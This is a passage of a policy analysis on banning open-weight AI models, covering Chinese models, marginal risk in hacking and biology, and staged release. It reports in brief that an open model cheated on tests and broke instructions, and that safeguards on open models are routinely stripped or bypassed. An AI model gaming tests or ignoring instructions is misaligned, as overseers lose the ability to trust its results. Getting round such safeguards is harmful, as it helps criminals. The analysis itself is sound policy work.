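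Open-weight models offer much weaker protection against concentrated control. Unless open developers make nearly all their progress on their own, the leading companies keep a large private lead for years. Outsiders would not know how large that lead is, because the companies have stopped publishing. If a Chinese developer did catch up, it might decide its best model had become too valuable to give away.

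Open models would at least help people notice the slowdown. The subscribers suing the four AI companies need to show how good the models would have been without an agreement, and they could use developers outside the agreement as a comparison. If open models kept gaining 14 points a year while the leaders' products stopped improving, the plaintiffs would have a much better case than they have now. The companies could reply that they were being careful, or that followers always progress faster than leaders.

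People who want a slowdown for safety would see the same competition as the problem. Amodei would answer it by restricting chips and cracking down on distillation. In the middle row, half of the open models' progress comes from copying. If a crackdown ended the copying completely, open models would improve by 7 points a year from the start and would need about 14 months, instead of seven, to match what the leading companies sell. The companies would have twice as long to work on safety before competition forced them to release a better model, but their customers would also wait twice as long for an equally good alternative.

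## Whether to ban open-weight models

Some officials would both stop Chinese developers from copying American models and keep Americans from using the finished Chinese models. People use "ban" for at least three rules. One would forbid American companies to use Chinese models. Another would forbid American developers to publish the weights of a model above some level of danger. A third would apply only to government agencies and their contractors, and could cover either kind of model.

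| Ban | Who has to obey | Main danger it addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using Chinese models | American companies, perhaps including cloud providers | Dependence on China, hidden flaws | Officials discussed it and backed off |
| Publishing US models above a danger threshold | American developers | Misuse by criminals | No such law |
| Either kind in government work | Agencies and contractors | Sabotage, leaks | Partly in force, for Chinese models |

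### What officials have proposed

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and within days parts of the administration were again pushing for a ban on Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials had considered four measures the year before:

- putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist;
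- issuing a security advisory to discourage companies from using their models;
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using Commerce's powers over supply chains against the models.

Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. By July some of those colleagues had left, and the officials most worried about security had more influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government might sanction Chinese developers for intellectual property theft. He said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese ones, Tom's Hardware reports. Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the developers, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report.

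The Entity List is a limited tool against open-weight models because it restricts what American companies may supply to a listed company, not whether they may download files it has published. Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 model to investigate the July break-in when Z.ai was already on the list.

Officials could also leave Chinese models legal but discourage companies from using them. Dean Ball of OpenAI described how, in a post that The Decoder quotes: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." He warned that if the government frightened the big cloud companies too, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers".

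Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the House committee chairs whose November report named Airbnb and DoorDash, made narrower proposals. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight program, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a ban on those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairs also want an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models a product contains. One of their examples, the coding company Anysphere, supports this idea. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognized the underlying model.

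The chairs mainly compare Chinese models to telecom equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In their foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China write that a House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. But their evidence suggests that models are easier to replace. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Models may be harder to find than radio equipment, though, because a company can rename one and build it into something else.

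### What the government has adopted

The administration has not adopted a general ban. The Decoder reports that the administration turned to making American models more competitive after an outcry from Silicon Valley. Its framework for reviewing advanced models before release is voluntary and covers closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from Chinese models.

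In September three federal agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024 through "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The advisory forbids nothing. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill moving through Congress that month would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

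Restrictions on government use have gone further. The defense law that Congress passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and restricted contractors' use of it. The House chairs would extend that approach to Chinese models in all federal contract work.

A ban on government use of foreign open-weight models is the easiest of the three bans to defend. Agencies handle secrets, so a model with a hidden loyalty could do unusual damage there, and they can usually afford an American alternative. The ban needs an exception for testing so that federal evaluators can study the models that worry them. Banning government use makes less sense for dangerous American open-weight models, because the danger comes from criminals who download them, and the ban would not stop those downloads.

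### The argument for a wider ban

Supporters of a ban on open-weight models argue that nobody can recall weights after their release, and that anyone who has them can strip out the safeguards. They conclude that a capable enough model adds marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people could already do with other tools. They believe an American ban would cut attackers off from such models and prevent enough harm to outweigh the loss of openness.

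### Recall and safeguards

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, concludes that a developer that releases the weights permanently loses many of its ways to detect and stop misuse.

Permanence makes even a small risk add up. If a model has a 1% chance each year of enabling a disaster, a developer that can withdraw it after one year has accepted a 1% risk. If people keep using it for ten years, the risk is

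1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

But an old model also becomes less dangerous as software companies fix the flaws it can find. If the yearly risk halves every year, the ten-year total is only about 2%. The risk from hacking probably falls like this. The risk from knowing how to make a biological weapon would fall more slowly, because nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses the way companies fix software.

Safeguards on open models are also weak in practice. The House chairs say removing them costs a few thousand dollars in computing, and users can often get past them without removing them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which gains from the comparison, but government testers had similar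 experiences with other models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, so the testers asked again.

People can also get around the safeguards on closed models. The June order against Claude Fable 5 followed reports of a way to do this, but Anthropic could change the model's safeguards for every user at once.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data can work better than adding safeguards later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models given safeguards after training, and performed no worse on unrelated subjects.

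So the claim that users can always strip out safeguards is too strong when dangerous knowledge was filtered out of the training data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the conversation. Their models were also tiny compared with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Filtering is probably much less useful against hacking, since finding and fixing a bug takes largely the same skills as exploiting one. Z.ai wanted GLM-5.3 to have these skills and trained it specifically to find security flaws.

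### How much danger a release adds

Many warnings about open models describe something harmful that a model can do but leave out what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method for assessing marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds. An analyst names a specific threat and establishes how large the risk already is and how well existing defenses work. The analyst then presents evidence of what the open model adds, estimates how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

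Suppose that without a new model, criminals attempt 1,000 serious attacks a year and 2% succeed, for 20 successes. The model makes attacks cheaper and more effective, so criminals now make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, for 45 successes. The marginal risk is the 25 additional successful attacks a year, not all 45. If defenders use the same model to fix flaws and cut the success rate to 1.5%, there are 22.5 successes and the marginal risk is only 2.5. If the success rate falls below about 1.33%, the release makes people safer despite the extra attempts.

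For biology, the best experiment is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted tasks modeled on a workflow for producing viruses. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, so the trial showed no sign of a large benefit from AI.

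However, the trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Those percentages correspond to about four and five people, and a trial with groups this size would detect a doubling of the success rate only about one time in four. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The novices also used models from mid-2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, so people can now download a better model than the novices had. Because the participants were novices, the trial also provides little evidence about how much AI helps trained biologists.

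The evidence on hacking is more worrying, and much of it is recent. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and also had them attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Despite that short lag, large differences remained in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 real browser flaws, it never gained full control, whereas the best models did so for about 20. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real companies should be harder to attack.

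GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap further in August. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, according to Baptista and Chen. The government testers had measured 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai ran its test itself, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, also concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public five months earlier, could do the same. Benchmark scores may still exaggerate the model's ability somewhat. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks but violate instructions in separate tests.

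Criminals use open models. The House chairs cite public reports that someone used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. It is unclear from either case how well the attackers would have done without AI. The marginal risk in hacking is still probably real and growing, but nobody has shown a large marginal risk from novices in biology.

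### Whether attackers would lose access

A ban on using Chinese models would do almost nothing to keep them from criminals. Someone already planning a serious crime would not be deterred by it, and an attacker in another country would not be subject to it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that the government could hardly enforce a ban on files that people have already downloaded. If American websites stopped distributing the models, foreign ones would continue.

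A ban that covered cloud companies could make attacks a little harder, because most people rent the chips they use to run large models. But GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion weights, needs only two data center chips, compared with six for Ergo, and an attacker can rent them abroad. Even doubling the price of an attack would deter few criminals. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

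A ban on publishing dangerous American models would prevent criminals from downloading them, but it only helps if the American model would have been the first with that ability. In early December the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days on Raschka's index, so criminals would have lost little if Amazon had been barred from publishing it.

Meta is a more important case because publishing Muse Wonder could give criminals near-frontier abilities months before a Chinese developer offered them, if the model is as good as Meta says. Defenders can make good use of those months. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview let selected defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. A release ban would therefore mainly give defenders more time, at most the several months by which open models lag.

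### What everyone else would give up

A ban on use would mainly affect law-abiding businesses. Airbnb told the House committees that it runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Since the servers are in the United States, the models pose little risk of sending customers' data directly to China.

If Chinese models save American companies $1 billion a year and criminals using open models do $10 billion of extra damage, the ban would have to prevent a tenth of that damage to cover its cost. Criminals would ignore the ban, so it would prevent far less. A government worried about dependence on China might accept the cost anyway, but it could get much of the benefit by limiting the ban to power grids and other sensitive systems, as the House chairs suggest.

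A ban would also deprive defenders of useful tools. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet. The company argues that an open world "must also have an open shield." Independent support for that argument came in July, when closed models refused to analyze the attack on Hugging Face. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems.

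But an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and a hospital may take months to install a fix. Defenders gain more from a model if they get it before attackers do. The timing is worse in biology. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei worries that a capable model might help people turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defense would take years even in the best case. Open release is easier to justify for a model that finds software bugs than for one that could help start a pandemic.

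Whether to ban the release of an open-weight model depends on how much danger the release would add. If publishing a model created a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 20 million people, it would cause 2,000 expected deaths a year. Few people would accept that in exchange for cheaper customer service. If a model would lead to only a few more computer break-ins, cheaper software and better research might well justify releasing it.

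### The companies' positions

David Sacks wrote in July that the leading closed labs, already a duopoly in revenue, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by the technology adviser Eric Miller, compares Amodei's proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so costly that no generic drugmaker could get through it.

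Amodei calls harmless open models a public good and says banning businesses from using open models would be protectionist, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He also thinks such a ban wouldn't address the threat he fears most, since an authoritarian government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and secret police. But he thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones, because developers can't control them after release, and he wants the mandatory safety tests he proposes to cover both kinds.

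The two men disagree more about which models would pass the tests than about today's harmless models. If officials test closed models with their filters switched on, an open model with the same abilities will fail more often, because its users can remove any filter. If officials test every model without safeguards, as AISI and CAISI did in July, they treat the two alike but ignore that criminals can use open models more easily. A fair law would have to state explicitly that open models above the threshold face a stricter standard. Sacks is right that this would benefit closed companies, but that does not make the standard wrong.

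OpenAI's position has been less clear. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson also said that advances in Chinese models were "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework for evaluating models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reports that Greg Brockman told reporters on July 23 that "having more models is a good thing". OpenAI soon signed the letter defending open weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that on August 17, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Brockman warned about open models with hacking skills near the best available.

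Those statements are compatible if OpenAI favors most open models and fears a few, but its emphasis has changed with the circumstances. Forlini suggests a commercial reason for the July stance, which is that OpenAI had just gone through government scrutiny before launching GPT-5.6 Sol and may not have wanted officials deciding which models companies can offer.

### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can reduce the risk of an irreversible mistake by delaying the release of a model's weights, which cannot be undone. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up co-founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, favors a staged path from monitored access to full release. A developer first runs the model on its own machines, where it can see how people use the model and shut off access. It can then let outsiders retrain the model there, which shows how well the safeguards survive retraining.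 Thinking Machines already sells a service called Tinker that lets customers retrain open models on its computers. The developer publishes the weights only if the earlier stages have revealed nothing alarming.

The stages are useful because monitored use provides information while the developer can still act on it. Let *d* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *r* the chance that monitoring reveals the danger, and *H* the harm from publishing a dangerous model. If waiting costs users *B* dollars a month, a wait of *m* months is worthwhile when

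*r* × *d* × *H* > *m* × *B*.

If there is a 1% chance of danger, a 50% chance of finding it and a potential harm of $100 billion, the left side is $500 million. If users lose $50 million a month, a three-month wait costs $150 million, so it is clearly worthwhile. If the harm would be only $10 billion, the left side falls to $50 million and the developer should wait no more than a month. *B* is smaller than it may seem because most customers can use the model through the developer's service in the meantime. The delay mainly hurts those who need a private copy.

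Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. It then published the weights for anyone to use or alter. According to Axios, the company admitted it could not control what people did with the model afterward. Two weeks gives defenders little time to repair flaws in software that millions of people run. By comparison, the defenders who used Mythos Preview had about five months.

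Staged release has limits even when a developer is patient. A criminal who knows that the company is watching can wait for the weights. Monitoring also reveals little about dangers that appear only after someone retrains the model in a way the testers did not think of. And a developer needs to decide beforehand what would make it stop, or commercial pressure will push it through the stages regardless of what it finds. For some models, the right decision will be never to release the weights.

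### When a foreign model crosses the line

Suppose Congress forbade American developers to publish the weights of any model that scores above 50% on a test of building working attacks. If a Chinese developer then published the weights of a model that scores 54%, about what Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3, an American company that had just finished a model that scores 52% still could not publish its own.

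| Who | What the law does to them |
|---|---|
| The American company | It may sell access to its model but may not publish the weights |
| Leading closed developers | Nothing changes, and they face one fewer American open rival |
| American customers who need their own copy | They can use the Chinese model, or a weaker American one |
| An American start-up that adapts the Chinese model | It may be unable to publish its version, depending on how the law defines a developer |
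| The Chinese developer | Nothing, as long as it publishes from China |
| A criminal | Nothing, because the stronger model is a download away |

The law now constrains almost none of the people it was meant to stop. The American model would add little risk, though perhaps some, because two models with similar scores may find different flaws. Meanwhile, customers become more dependent on China, which the House chairs want to prevent.

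If Congress had also banned the use of Chinese models, the combination would be the worst available policy for cyber defense. Attackers would still have a model that scores 54%, while an American hospital that obeyed the law would have to investigate an attack with a weaker open model or a closed one that might refuse the request.

Congress could let the threshold move, so that American developers may publish any model no more dangerous than those people can already download. This follows from the idea of marginal risk, but the allowed margin has to be small. If each new model could score two points above the last one, ten releases would raise the level by 20 points, and every developer could truthfully say that it had added almost nothing. A moving threshold also lets the least careful foreign developer set the American standard. That may be tolerable for hacking, since defenders will need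 equally good tools anyway, but it is much harder to accept for biological weapons. A second dangerous model could still add risk there if it was easier to use, so Congress might keep a fixed limit on biological capabilities even after a foreign developer had passed it.

Only a measure that affects the foreign developer can prevent the original release. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market depend on safety tests, wherever a model comes from. That would give a Chinese company with paying American customers a reason to take the tests. It would give less leverage over published weights, because American companies can use them without paying the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer.

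Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too. China may also have its own reasons to restrict access to its models. The House chairs say it has reportedly considered limiting foreigners' access to its most advanced ones. This would keep some dangerous weights from criminals, and Airbnb would still have its existing copies.
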